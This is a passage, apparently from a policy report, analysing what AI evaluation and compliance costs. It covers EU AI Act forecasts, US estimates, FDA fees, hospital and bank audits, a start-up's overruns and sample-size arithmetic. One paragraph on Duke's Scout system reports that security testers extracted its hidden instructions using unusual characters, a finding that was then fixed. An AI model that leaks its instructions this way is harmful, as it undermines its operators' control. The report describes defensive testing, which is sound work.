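| Information for users | 113 hours | €0 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 hours | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 hours | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 hours | €18,300 | €29,277 |

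The robustness and accuracy row includes most of the testing and makes up 37% of the total. Documents and information, which are mostly paperwork, make up 27%. The rows don't fully separate testing from other work. The robustness and accuracy row also includes writing an explanation of the accuracy score for laypeople, and the training-data row includes some testing for bias.

The testing budget in Renda and colleagues' forecast has to cover accuracy calculations, outside test data, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, sessions with external experts, and controlled studies in real-world conditions. They allow about 40 hours of staff time for everything under robustness, including the real-world studies. The extra money pays for security testing and a twentieth of a data scientist's year. A hospital studying whether patients follow its chatbot's advice would probably use up the 40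 hours before recruiting anyone. The forecast therefore covers routine testing and perhaps a cheap check of a task assumption, but not a serious test of an outcome assumption.

To turn the cost per system into a percentage, Renda and colleagues assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. They took this number from price guides on the websites of marketing and software firms, which are weak evidence for a number that determines the percentage. Dividing €29,277 by €170,000 gives 17%, the figure that later caused trouble. They argue that the exact development cost hardly matters, because they asked industry experts to judge the compliance costs in relation to it. This is only partly convincing, because they calculated the compliance costs from minutes and wages, and the same work on a system that cost €340,000 would come to less than 9%. Their method avoids this by counting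 the more expensive system as two units with twice the compliance cost, but that is also an assumption.

The assumed wage matters at least as much. Most of the experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI, but Renda and colleagues kept it because it is an EU average. At €64 an hour for all the labour, the cost per system would rise to about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost. The estimate also excludes the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, and the income a firm loses while it waits for a certificate. As the worked example showed, a two-month delay can cost a firm more than the test is worth to it.

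The last step is to scale up to the whole economy:

total cost = (AI investment ÷ €170,000) × share of systems covered × €29,277 × (1 − b)

where b is the share of the work that firms would do without the law. AI investment was itself a forecast. Depending on which market research firm Renda and colleagues followed, the EU would invest either €32bn or €66bn in 2025. The formula also counts each system once, in the year of the investment, although €12,800 of the cost is for staff whom the firm would presumably need in later years as well.

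### Money that firms would have spent anyway

The b in the formula stands for business-as-usual cost, the spending a firm would make without the rule. A company that sells a diagnostic chatbot will measure its accuracy even if no law requires it, since few hospitals would buy the product otherwise. A forecast of the law's cost should leave that spending out.

Renda and colleagues had no data on how much testing firms already did, so they used data intensity, an index of how heavily each sector relies on data, as a substitute. They assumed that the IT industry, which has the highest score, already did half of the required work, and they gave other sectors smaller deductions in proportion to their scores. They also assumed that the other sectors would catch up as they learned, so the deduction for health care grows from 7% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, and the one for finance grows from 8% to the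 full 50%. The average deduction reaches 36%, which reduces the cost per system from €29,277 to €18,629.

Some deduction is clearly right, but its size is mostly a guess about how fast firms learn. Data intensity is also a poor measure of how much a firm tests, because a bank may process a lot of data without ever having checked whether its credit model works for a new group of customers.

The Commission went further in its own 2021 calculation. It treated the whole €10,733 for robustness and accuracy as money any competent firm would spend anyway, and it assigned human oversight to the organisations that use the systems. This left developers with about €10,000 per system, or €6,000–7,000 after a deduction for existing practice. On this view, nearly all of the extra expense would come from data work and paperwork, and almost none from testing.

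However, if firms would have tested anyway, preventing failures through that testing can't be counted as a benefit of the law. In the worked example, the firm buys the €50,000 test voluntarily, so requiring it adds neither cost nor benefit. A requirement would make a difference only for the €150,000 test, where the firm bears the full extra cost. A forecast that is low because of a large business-as-usual deduction is therefore weak evidence that a rule is worth having. A proper comparison would make the same deduction from the benefits, but the totals in the EU dispute don't include benefits.

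### The dispute over €31 billion

The best-known critical estimate came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* predicted that the annual cost would reach €10.9bn by 2025 and that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Haataja and Bryson, who also criticise the Commission's analysis, describe the Center as a "high-profile US lobbyist". CEPS also had an interest in the dispute because it was defending its own work for the Commission.

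The €31bn comes from yearly costs that Renda and colleagues published for the case in which the law covers every AI system, the market grows quickly and firms do not already do any of the work it requires. The costs for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3bn. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objects that the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which Renda and colleagues had assumed to be 10% of all AI systems, and that most firms already meet some of the requirements.

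The yearly figures in the study make it possible to change one assumption at a time:

| Total for the EU, 2021–2025 | Fast market growth | Slow market growth |
|---|---|---|
| All systems, no deduction | €31.3bn | €13.6bn |
| 10% of systems, no deduction | €3.1bn | €1.4bn |
| 10% of systems, with deduction | €2.4bn | €1.0bn |

Applying the 10% share alone reduces €31bn to about €3bn. The business-as-usual deduction, which is much harder to estimate, then removes only another €0.7bn. So CEPS is right about the main error, and its argument hardly depends on the doubtful data intensity index.

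The 10% is also an assumption, and Renda and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew the real share. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, which would put the total at €1.6–4.7bn before the deduction. Mueller argued that the Act would classify more than a third of the non-financial economy as high-risk. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, the draft covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. Even if 35% of systems were high-risk, the total would be about €11bn, roughly a third of Mueller's figure.

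ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes Mueller, who seems to have recognised the central issue, as saying that the debate rests on "what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". Later that year, Barczentewicz and Mueller argued in *More Than Meets The AI* (2021) that the draft defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software. This is a better objection than the €31bn cost forecast, because a broader definition means that more systems bear the cost per system, even if the high-risk share stays the same.

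The predicted fall in investment looks even less plausible. If compliance adds 17% to the cost of a tenth of all systems, the average cost of AI rises by 1.7%. For investment to fall by almost 20%, firms would have to cut their spending by more than 10% for every 1% increase in cost. Some firms might well avoid high-risk products, as a few told Renda and colleagues they would, but they could invest the money in other AI systems instead.

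CEPS's reply also makes the cost look somewhat smaller than its own study does. The €2.4bn covers meeting the requirements but not the conformity assessments that check compliance. Renda and colleagues estimated that these would add about €2.0bn over the same five years, for a total of €4.4bn.

That addition is probably too high for the law that the EU eventually passed. It assumes that an outside body examines every high-risk system, whereas most of the standalone uses in the final Act need only the provider's internal control. For a standalone system, Renda and colleagues put an outside examination at €23,000:

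- €4,800 for the firm to write the technical file
- €6,400 for the outside body to review it
- €4,200 to audit data and records
- €7,600 to test the system

Testing therefore accounts for about a third of the cost, and it is the most uncertain part. Renda and colleagues found that testing other regulated products cost between €100 and €1m, and they used an average of €10,000 for comparison. Experts at the workshop thought testing AI would cost more because no common test procedures existed.

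Forecasts of the Act's costs for 2021 to 2025 can't be tested against experience. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, but its high-risk requirements still don't apply to anyone, although some firms have spent money preparing. ITIF continues to argue that the Act is too expensive. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) contends that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs, but doesn't estimate those costs. The article's main financial figures are for fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover and apply only to companies that don't comply.

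### The €400,000 small firm

Mueller's other headline figure was a cost of up to €400,000 for a typical small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system. This estimate is better supported than the €31bn figure.

Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm with 100 employees would spend €193,000–330,000 to set up a quality management system and take one product through assessment, and then €71,400 a year. CEPS complained that Mueller had probably got his €400,000 figure by just adding €330,000 and €71,400. He probably had, but Renda and colleagues do the same addition in their study and give a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm without an existing system. His figure is a fair report of the top of that range.

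The estimate is a poor guide to what a typical firm would pay. For a firm with 50 employees, the first-year range falls to €216,000–319,000. A firm with 100 employees that already has a quality management system would pay €117,750–174,800 at the start, and any firm can spread much of the cost over several products. Only providers must have such a system, so a hospital that just buys a chatbot doesn't need one.

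All of these figures come from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a hypothetical firm launching a single medical device. Six of the eleven workshop participants who commented thought his figures were the most realistic. This is reasonable evidence for medical devices, where outside audits are routine, but much weaker evidence for software that screens job applicants.

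The yearly cost estimate is also inconsistent. Renda and colleagues write that for firms that already have a quality management system, the cost of maintaining it is indistinguishable from business as usual. But their table lists the same €71,400 a year for those firms as for all others, of which €62,400 is the salary of one full-time employee.

Almost none of the €400,000 is for testing the AI system. The largest item is setting up the quality system, at up to €160,100. Auditing that system costs up to €65,100, and an information security system costs €62,550, including its own audit. Most of the rest is documentation, training, the outside body's review and the yearly salary. A small firm could spend the full amount without testing its chatbot on any patient messages, so cutting back on testing would do very little to reduce what the Act costs small firms.

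There was also disagreement about whether to count the cost of quality management systems. Commission staff told the reporter in the ITIF article that their assessment left it out because most companies that make AI systems already have such a system, and that including the cost would be "misleading". This is probably right for established medical device manufacturers. But Renda and colleagues expected small firms to be less likely to have one, so the Commission left out what may be the largest expense for the firms it was most worried about.

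### What the Commission expected its amendments to save

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act, partly to reduce costs. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) puts the savings at €297.2–433.2m. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no options worth comparing. It published the savings calculation separately, in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), SWD(2025) 836.

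| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End firms' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75m |
| Delay the high-risk rules until standards are ready | 34% of €200–600m | €68–204m |
| Supervise more systems centrally | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7m |
| Extend simpler paperwork to somewhat larger firms | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5m |
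| End registration of exempted systems | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15m |

Between half and three quarters of the saving comes from the first row, which covers staff training, not the evaluation of AI systems. The figure of €1,000 per firm is a rough guess. In a survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early, 36% expected this duty to cost them up to €10,000 a year. The Commission reasoned that the average must be much lower, because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many firms train their staff anyway.

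The second row matters most for evaluation. The Commission assumed that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost 34% more without agreed technical standards than with them, and that a delay would avoid this increase. The 34% comes from the same survey, which had 44 responses in total. A fifth of those who answered the question expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected an increase of 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure.

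The Commission doesn't explain how it averaged these answers. The average is exactly 34% if the top group is counted as 80%, the middle groups at their midpoints, and everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving out those who gave no figure would raise the average to 57% and the saving to about €113–340m. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 or 30 companies answered this question. The estimate is too fragile to support a figure as precise as €297.2m.

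The €200–600m in the same row is the Commission's 2021 forecast of €100–500m a year for compliance plus €100m for verification. That forecast was based on the costs per system that Renda and colleagues calculated. The saving on paperwork is also based on their work, since it is a quarter of the roughly €8,000 they estimated for documents and information. The 2025 figures are therefore not an independent check on the 2021 ones.

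The paperwork row contains an error too. The European Commission starts with 38,000 firms of the relevant size, of which 41% use AI. A third of those develop it, and a tenth of those developers make high-risk systems, which gives about 520 firms. The table lists 1,250, which is roughly the result if the 41% is left out. The error amounts to only about €1.5m.

A bigger problem is that the Commission adds up annual savings but doesn't say what period the total covers. The saving from a delay lasts only as long as the delay, while the saving on staff training would recur every year. The total is also an estimate for the proposal, not a measurement of what the regulation adopted in July 2026 has saved. The "up to €5 billion" by 2029 in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) is a different figure, which covers a whole package of digital laws.

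According to the staff working document, the Commission ran its survey because other information on compliance costs was limited, and it made no estimate for several of the other amendments because it had no reliable data.

### American forecasts

Economists who assessed California's draft privacy rules used much the same method as Renda and colleagues. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reviews the California figures for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. The draft rules required some firms to assess the risks of how they process personal data. They also required firms that use automated systems for important decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, to notify people beforehand and let them opt out.

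The economists estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per firm. For automated decisions, they estimated 240–360 hours of a programmer's time, or $21,874–32,810. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 firms covered by California's privacy law would have to comply, so they calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of them and averaged the three results.

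| Part of the draft rules | First-year cost | Yearly cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0bn | $308–615m |
| Automated decisions | $835m | $125–250m |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369m | none estimated |
| Risk assessments | $207m | $31–62m |

The total for the first year is about $3.4bn, most of it for cybersecurity audits. Only a quarter concerns automated decisions, and most of that quarter seems to be for building notices and opt-outs, so the total is a poor measure of what evaluating AI would cost. The figures are for the draft rules and would change if a later version covered different firms or systems.

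Rinehart objects to averaging the three scenarios and prefers to assume that all 52,326 firms must comply. That is a sensible upper limit but not obviously the best estimate, because the draft applied only to firms with certain kinds of processing. Rinehart makes a stronger point about wages. A small firm without specialists would have to hire a consultant, and at a market rate of $148 an hour, the same risk assessment would cost $17,760 instead of $6,768. As in the EU, a single assumption about pay can change the result by a factor of two or three.

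Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. The official forecast for the first year of risk assessments was 120 hours, while Claude and Grok gave 400–580 and ChatGPT gave 90–250. Rinehart takes the generally higher answers as a sign that official forecasts are too low. The answers are weak evidence, because the chatbots also had no data from firms that had complied, and their estimates differed by a factor of up to six.

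The US government has forecast reporting costs for the most advanced general-purpose models, but not testing costs. The Department of Commerce proposed that developers of these models report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each, and did not convert the hours into dollars. At the $100.61 an hour that the Californian economists used for lawyers, this would be about $33,500 a year per company. Industry associations called the estimate far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000–815,500 a year. Both figures are small next to the cost of developing such a model, and neither helps estimate the cost of testing one for dangerous capabilities.

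Past forecasts of this kind have been wrong in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 official paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. One estimate was too low by as much as $270m, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on individual analysts' judgement, and hardly anyone checked later how long firms took to fill in the forms.

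## Records: what evaluation has cost firms, hospitals and banks

Actual spending would be better evidence than a forecast, but few organisations publish it. One reason, according to Wu and Liu (2023) in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, is that accounting standards let a company leave compliance costs out of its financial reports when the amounts are too small to matter to investors. The money often ends up under research and development or administration. For example, the time an engineer spends answering a regulator's questions is recorded as engineering. Wu and Liu run a company whose own compliance costs went far over budget, which is presumably why they wrote about them. Firms whose costs matched their budgets have less reason to write an article, so the published cases probably overrepresent expensive ones.

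### What the FDA charges

Regulators' fees are the easiest cost to establish. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists these for submissions between October 2026 and September 2027:

| Route to market | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |

The standard fees rose by about 10% in a year, and most manufacturers also pay $13,785 a year to register each establishment. Apparently no authorised device uses generative AI, so the maker of the symptom chatbot would probably have to take the de novo route. At the standard rate, it would pay about $162,000 more for the review than the maker of another scan reader.

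These fees cover the FDA's work on the submission. The manufacturer pays separately for the studies in it, and the fee is the same whether those studies were randomised trials or a reanalysis of old scans. The fee is therefore a rough minimum price for reaching the market but a very poor guide to the cost of testing. A firm can avoid the 510(k) fee by using an accredited outside reviewer, who presumably charges for the work. The fee does give some idea of what a manufacturer saves by agreeing future updates with the FDA in advance, which is about $28,653 for each new 510(k) submission avoided, plus the wait.

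### What hospitals have spent on checking models

The most detailed record comes from Stanford, where Lu, Sattler and colleagues audited two models that predict whether a patient will die within a year (*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, 2022). Doctors use the predictions to decide which patients to ask about their wishes for end-of-life care. One model came from Epic, which supplies the hospital's electronic records system, and Stanford built the other. The auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. They then compared the answers with the models' predictions, overall and by age, sex and ethnicity.

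The auditors also recorded their hours, which averaged 115 per setting across primary care, cancer wards and general hospital medicine. Analysing the data took the longest, at 48 hours. Where the auditors had to recruit doctors, they spent about 24 hours asking for answers and another 24 organising a reward of chocolates. The doctors needed only about seven hours to answer.

Nigam Shah, one of the auditors, told KFF Health News that auditing two models took 115 hours (*Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*). That is the average for one of the three settings, which took 145, 88 and 111 hours. The whole audit therefore took about 340 hours, unless the auditors counted some shared work more than once. At the two hourly rates from the Californian dispute, $56.40 and $148, one setting would cost about $6,500 or $17,000. For comparison, Renda and colleagues allowed an AI developer about 40 hours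 of staff time for everything under robustness.

The audit took only 115 hours partly because it assumed that doctors' guesses could stand in for deaths. Waiting to see who died would have added a year or two. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which doctors' answers to the same question identified anywhere from 12% to 93% of the patients who went on to die. The audit is therefore a good check of whether the models agree with Stanford's doctors, but a much weaker check of whether they predict death.

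In hospital medicine, Epic's model found 20% of the patients whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors, and Stanford's found 69%, partly because it flagged many more patients. An audit is worth paying for only if its results could change a decision. All ten of the decision-makers whom Lu and colleagues surveyed said such results would affect whether they used a model, though they might not act that way in practice. The audits took eight to ten months, mostly because people had other work and the auditors had to wait for replies. A delay like that could easily cost more than the staff time if it postponed a model's use, but one of these models was already in use during the audit.

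Deploying a model costs far more than auditing it. Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017), in *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*, report that it cost $217,138 to validate a tool that finds patients with high-risk kidney disease and integrate it into clinical work. *Machine Learning in Health Care* gives $220,000 for what seems to be the same project, but describes it as the cost of developing, validating and integrating the tool. The figure may therefore include building the tool, and neither source gives a separate cost for validation. Quoting $220,000 as the cost of validating a medical AI system probably overstates it by a lot.

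A Spanish hospital's figures have the same problem. Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis*, studied a system they had developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Installing it cost €200,000. Maintenance costs €100,000 a year, which would come to €500,000 over five years. It covers technical support, tracking the system's alerts and accuracy, and retraining it when its performance slips, but the figures don't separate evaluation from the rest.

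Their economic model allows a rough estimate of how useful the maintenance has to be. It assumes the system's savings are proportional to its accuracy, which it puts at 85%. On that assumption, maintenance pays for itself if it prevents an average loss of about ten percentage points of accuracy over the five years. A decline of that size is plausible. KFF Health News reports that a model at the University of Pennsylvania became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic, though that is a different measure. But the break-even point is probably too low, because Giglio and colleagues value each saved day in hospital at its average cost, which they describe as an upper bound. The hospital's costs were also already falling before the system arrived.

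Other costs never appear on an invoice. In *Paying for clinical AI*, Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026) describe a health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians software for writing up consultations, at no apparent extra cost per user. The health system still needed a ten-person team to install the software, train people and fix problems. They conclude that the full cost of validation and oversight is hard to capture. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of the research, finds that economic evaluations often omit continuous monitoring and retraining. The published costs of evaluation therefore look incomplete, and published returns on medical AI may be overstated.

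Some hospitals may lack the staff to do this work, whatever their budget. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe that a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to KFF Health News. The Stanford audit suggests this was too pessimistic about the best-equipped hospitals, but it may well be true of many others. Hospitals can reduce the work by saving the full review for the products that need it. The health system behind *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* has a data scientist ask a short set of questions first, and about half of the AI products it reviewed turned out to be low-risk. This is encouraging for staged evaluation, provided the questions don't miss dangerous products.

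Security and governance reviews took up about four of the six months between the trial and the launch of Scout, an AI system at Duke University's hospitals. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), who built Scout to search and summarise patients' records, describe it in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*. A randomised trial ended in December 2025 and found that Scout cut the time doctors needed for a task by 38%. The reviews then ran from January to late April 2026, and general access began on 9 July.

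Duke kept giving more staff access to Scout under research rules during the wait, which limited the harm from the delay. By July, 867 people had used it. But another 1,768 started within 29 days of the launch, so many doctors probably went without a useful tool for months. The security review did uncover several problems that the developers fixed before the launch. For example, testers could use unusual characters to extract more of Scout's hidden instructions than its developers intended, and nobody could independently verify the logs of who had asked what.

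### Banks, where testing assumptions is routine

Large American banks have tested the assumptions behind their models for years because their regulators expect it. The Federal Reserve and another regulator set out these expectations in 2011 in guidance called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it in April 2026.

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. Under the new guidance, it would check the model in three main ways:

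- **Conceptual soundness.** Experts examine the model's design, data and assumptions. During development, testers may also compare the results under alternative assumptions, which is sensitivity analysis in all but name.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares predicted defaults with actual ones.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still works as its customers, products and markets change.

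The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning review by people who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. This addresses the weakness of rules that require only testing.

Banks have an advantage over hospitals in outcomes analysis because they collect repayment records anyway. But they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

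The new guidance is less demanding than the old. According to a comparison by the consultancy Management Solutions, SR 11-7 had no size threshold and did not expressly exclude spreadsheet calculations. The 2026 version excludes simple spreadsheets and is mainly for banks with more than $30bn in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It covers a bank's ordinary credit-scoring model but not its chatbot, because it leaves out generative AI and AI agents. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, announces that the agencies will ask for information about banks' use of these systems.

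According to the consultancy KPMG, which welcomes the change, banks under the old guidance used much of their validation capacity on models that posed little risk and ran sensitivity tests as a formality, while the number of models grew and budgets stayed flat. This is KPMG's view, not a measurement, but such tests would have had little value because their results were unlikely to change any decision. Neither the new guidance nor the OCC's announcement includes an estimate of what banks spend on validation or what the change will save. The banks' experience is good evidence that large organisations can make assumption testing routine, but judging whether it is worth the money would require figures on staffing and prevented losses.

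### A start-up that had to write its own test

Wu and Liu are the chief operating officer and chief executive of PerceptIn, a start-up that has run small self-driving vehicles in several countries. It had budgeted for ordinary expenses such as a safety driver and a waterproof camera. They describe three places where the costs turned out to be much higher:

| Place | What the company paid for | Budget | Actual cost |
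|---|---|---|---|
| China | Simulating real situations at a test site | Nothing | $300,000 a year |
| A European city | A plan for reducing risk in 40 scenarios, and answers to officials' questions | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Japan | Promotion, materials and marketing over more than two years | Not given | $500,000 |

China had no testing standards for such vehicles, so PerceptIn had to design its own testing plan. The site was meant to produce detailed test results and convince officials that the service was safe. In Europe the company expected to spend 20 working days but needed 400, because each answer from its engineers led to another round of questions. In Japan it used a publicity campaign to win the government's confidence before discussing permits.

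Wu and Liu put the average compliance cost of a deployment at $344,000, which is 2.3 times the average research and development cost of about $150,000. They contrast this ratio with the EU forecast of about 17%.

The comparison is unfair because the EU figure is for a product under a single law with defined requirements, whereas PerceptIn was negotiating with governments that had no settled procedure. The $150,000 seems to cover only the development work for one deployment, not the years spent creating the vehicle. The compliance figure also includes marketing. Wu and Liu don't show how they calculated the average, but the three cases average $333,000, so their figure probably includes the Japanese campaign. The Chinese and European cases average $250,000, or 1.7 times the development cost. Only the Chinese case is clearly about testing, and some of that money paid for demonstrations.

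Still, a twentyfold overrun is striking, and the explanation is plausible, because a company can't budget for a test when nobody has decided what counts as passing. Wu and Liu want a global standard and an agency modelled on the FDA, not fewer rules. Their case supports the European Commission's belief that requirements cost more before technical standards exist, although one start-up and a few dozen survey responses are limited evidence.

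### Fixed costs and reuse

The PerceptIn case is also part of a wider argument that evaluation rules favour large companies. If a cost is the same for every firm, it takes a bigger share of a small firm's revenue. Wu and Liu illustrate this with two invented companies. In both, 40% of revenue remains after the direct costs of the product. Other expenses then take 12% of revenue, and compliance costs that grow with sales take 5%. If F is the fixed cost of compliance and R is revenue, the profit margin is

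40% − 12% − 5% − F/R = 23% − F/R

| Fixed compliance cost | Margin with $2m revenue | Margin with $20m revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 13% | 22% |
| $600,000 | −7% | 20% |

At the higher cost, a company needs revenue of about $2.6m to break even. The arithmetic is right, but the simulation assumes that small and large companies face the same fixed cost, which is what critics of regulation need to prove. A larger company usually sells more products in more places, and may have to test each of them.

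The limited evidence suggests that smaller firms have lower costs, but not by much. Renda and colleagues used one expert's estimate, in which halving a firm from 100 employees to 50 cuts the first-year cost of a quality management system and one assessment by only about a fifth. In an earlier paper, *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), Wu and Liu argue that start-ups must deal with compliance from their first day and can exhaust themselves filing the same paperwork with different offices.

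A regulator can offset some of this by charging small firms less. The FDA charges them a quarter of the standard fee for each of the three main routes, but premarket approval would still cost a company with $2m in annual sales 8% of its revenue. Under its next fee programme, the FDA plans to lower fees for domestic firms and waive certain fees for some small American businesses. The company would still have to pay the full cost of the studies itself.

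The usual reply is that the first product bears most of the cost and later ones reuse its procedures, code and trained staff. If the one-off cost is F and each product costs a further v, the average over n products is F/n + v. Lu and colleagues provide rare evidence on both. They classified 40 of their 115 hours as time spent rewriting code and presentations, and estimated that they could repeat the same audit in 75. Those 75 hours would recur with every audit, so the average over ten would be 79 hours, about a third less than the first took.

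This is the auditors' estimate for repeating the same study, not a record of a second one. A different model or hospital would probably need some new code. The 115 hours also leave out Stanford's earlier investment in putting its patients' records into a common format that the auditors could search easily. A hospital without such a format would have to spend more before it could start.

PerceptIn's experience is inconclusive. The company already had an international brand when it discussed permits with the Japanese government, but it had also needed a successful project in Japan, which took more than two years to prepare and start.

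Reuse also does little for a start-up with only one product. If anything, it strengthens the fixed-cost argument, because a company with ten products can spread its one-off costs over all of them. Small firms would need to share costs, and Wu and Liu suggest that specialist companies could handle compliance for many start-ups. Hospitals could gain from sharing too. Sendak and colleagues estimate that if every multihospital system in the United States repeated the development and validation work on that one kidney tool, it would cost $38.8m in total. Shared software could avoid much of this duplication, but each hospital would still need to check that the tool works for its own patients.

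## Measurements: the samples, model runs and human checking that testing takes

A hospital has to collect cases before it can check that a tool works for its own patients. Raman and colleagues say it needs "only a few samples", and a standard statistical formula gives a specific number once the hospital decides how large a fall in accuracy it wants to detect.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the hospital compares the chatbot's accuracy on doctors' cases, p₁, with its accuracy on patients' own messages, p₂. Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives the number of cases for each group as

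n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two accuracies are really the same. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, known as the test's power, of detecting the fall if it is as large as the hospital supposed. In the chatbot trial, patients' wording reduced accuracy from 95% to 83%, and whole conversations reduced it further to 64%. The table adds two smaller falls.

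| Fall in accuracy | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 83% to 64% | 81 |
| 95% to 83% | 103 |
| 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| 95% to 93% | about 2,200 |

Raman and colleagues are therefore roughly right about their own example, if a hundred cases count as "a few", but they are wrong about small falls. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so smaller falls take many more cases to detect. A hospital that stops at 103 cases per group has only about a 9% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93%. In a service that handles 50,000 conversations a year, that fall would mean 1,000 more wrong answers, which could matter a lot if some of them are missed emergencies.

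The formula also slightly underestimates the number of cases needed. For a fall from 90% to 80%, it gives 196 cases per group, while MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a university research unit, lists 201.

A large enough benchmark already supplies the first group, so the hospital mainly has to pay for the second, its patients' messages. These don't come with correct answers, so a doctor has to judge each one. If each takes five minutes, 103 messages take about nine hours and 2,200 take more than 180. The 40 hours of staff time that Renda and colleagues allowed for all robustness work would cover 480 messages, which is enough to detect a fall of five points but not one of two.

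All of these numbers assume that each case is independent of the others. Writing new cases takes doctors' time, so testers may ask ten patients to describe the same case, and the ten results then partly repeat one another. If m results come from each case and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten descriptions per case and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the hospital needs 196 results instead of 103.

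The correlation can be much higher when the same system attempts the same task again. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an agent whose score on customer-service tasks fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be under 2%. Some tasks must therefore be consistently easy for the agent and others consistently hard, so rerunning old tasks provides much less information about average accuracy than running new ones.

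Testers can also reuse cases, for example by running each one once in a doctor's wording and once in a patient's. Because a case's difficulty affects both results, comparing the pairs usually takes fewer cases than the formula gives.

Testing an outcome assumption doesn't necessarily take a larger sample. In the chatbot trial, accuracy fell from 64% to 34% once real users made the decisions. By the same formula, detecting a fall of that size takes only about 40 cases per group. The expense comes from recruiting a person for each case and observing what they decide.

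### Testing several assumptions

A hospital with six doubtful assumptions could test them by changing one at a time, which takes seven set-ups including the original (k + 1 for k assumptions). Testing every combination takes 64 set-ups (2ᵏ). At 103 cases per set-up, changing one assumption at a time takes 721 cases, and testing every combination takes 6,592.

Changing one assumption at a time misses interactions, where the effect of one false assumption depends on another. Raman and colleagues tested three of the four possible set-ups for the chatbot's two task assumptions, leaving out doctors holding a conversation with it. Suppose, for illustration, that those conversations would score 90%. Conversation alone would then lower accuracy by 5 points, and patients' wording alone would lower it by 12. Adding the two losses predicts an accuracy of 78%, but accuracy with both is 64%, so changing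 one assumption at a time misses 14 points of the loss.

The missing set-up could also change whether wording or conversation ranks first. Raman and colleagues changed the wording first, and attributed 12 points to wording and 19 to conversation. If they had changed the conversation first, and the missing set-up had produced the invented 90%, they would have attributed 5 points to conversation and 26 to wording. A hospital that used only one of these orders might spend its money on the wrong problem.

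*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) rates changing one input at a time as cheap but unable to detect interactions. Its test example is

Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄

where every input lies between 0 and 1. If X₃ starts at 0, changing X₂ has no effect on Y at all, so an analyst would conclude that X₂ doesn't matter. If X₃ starts at 1, moving X₂ from 0 to 1 raises Y by a full point.

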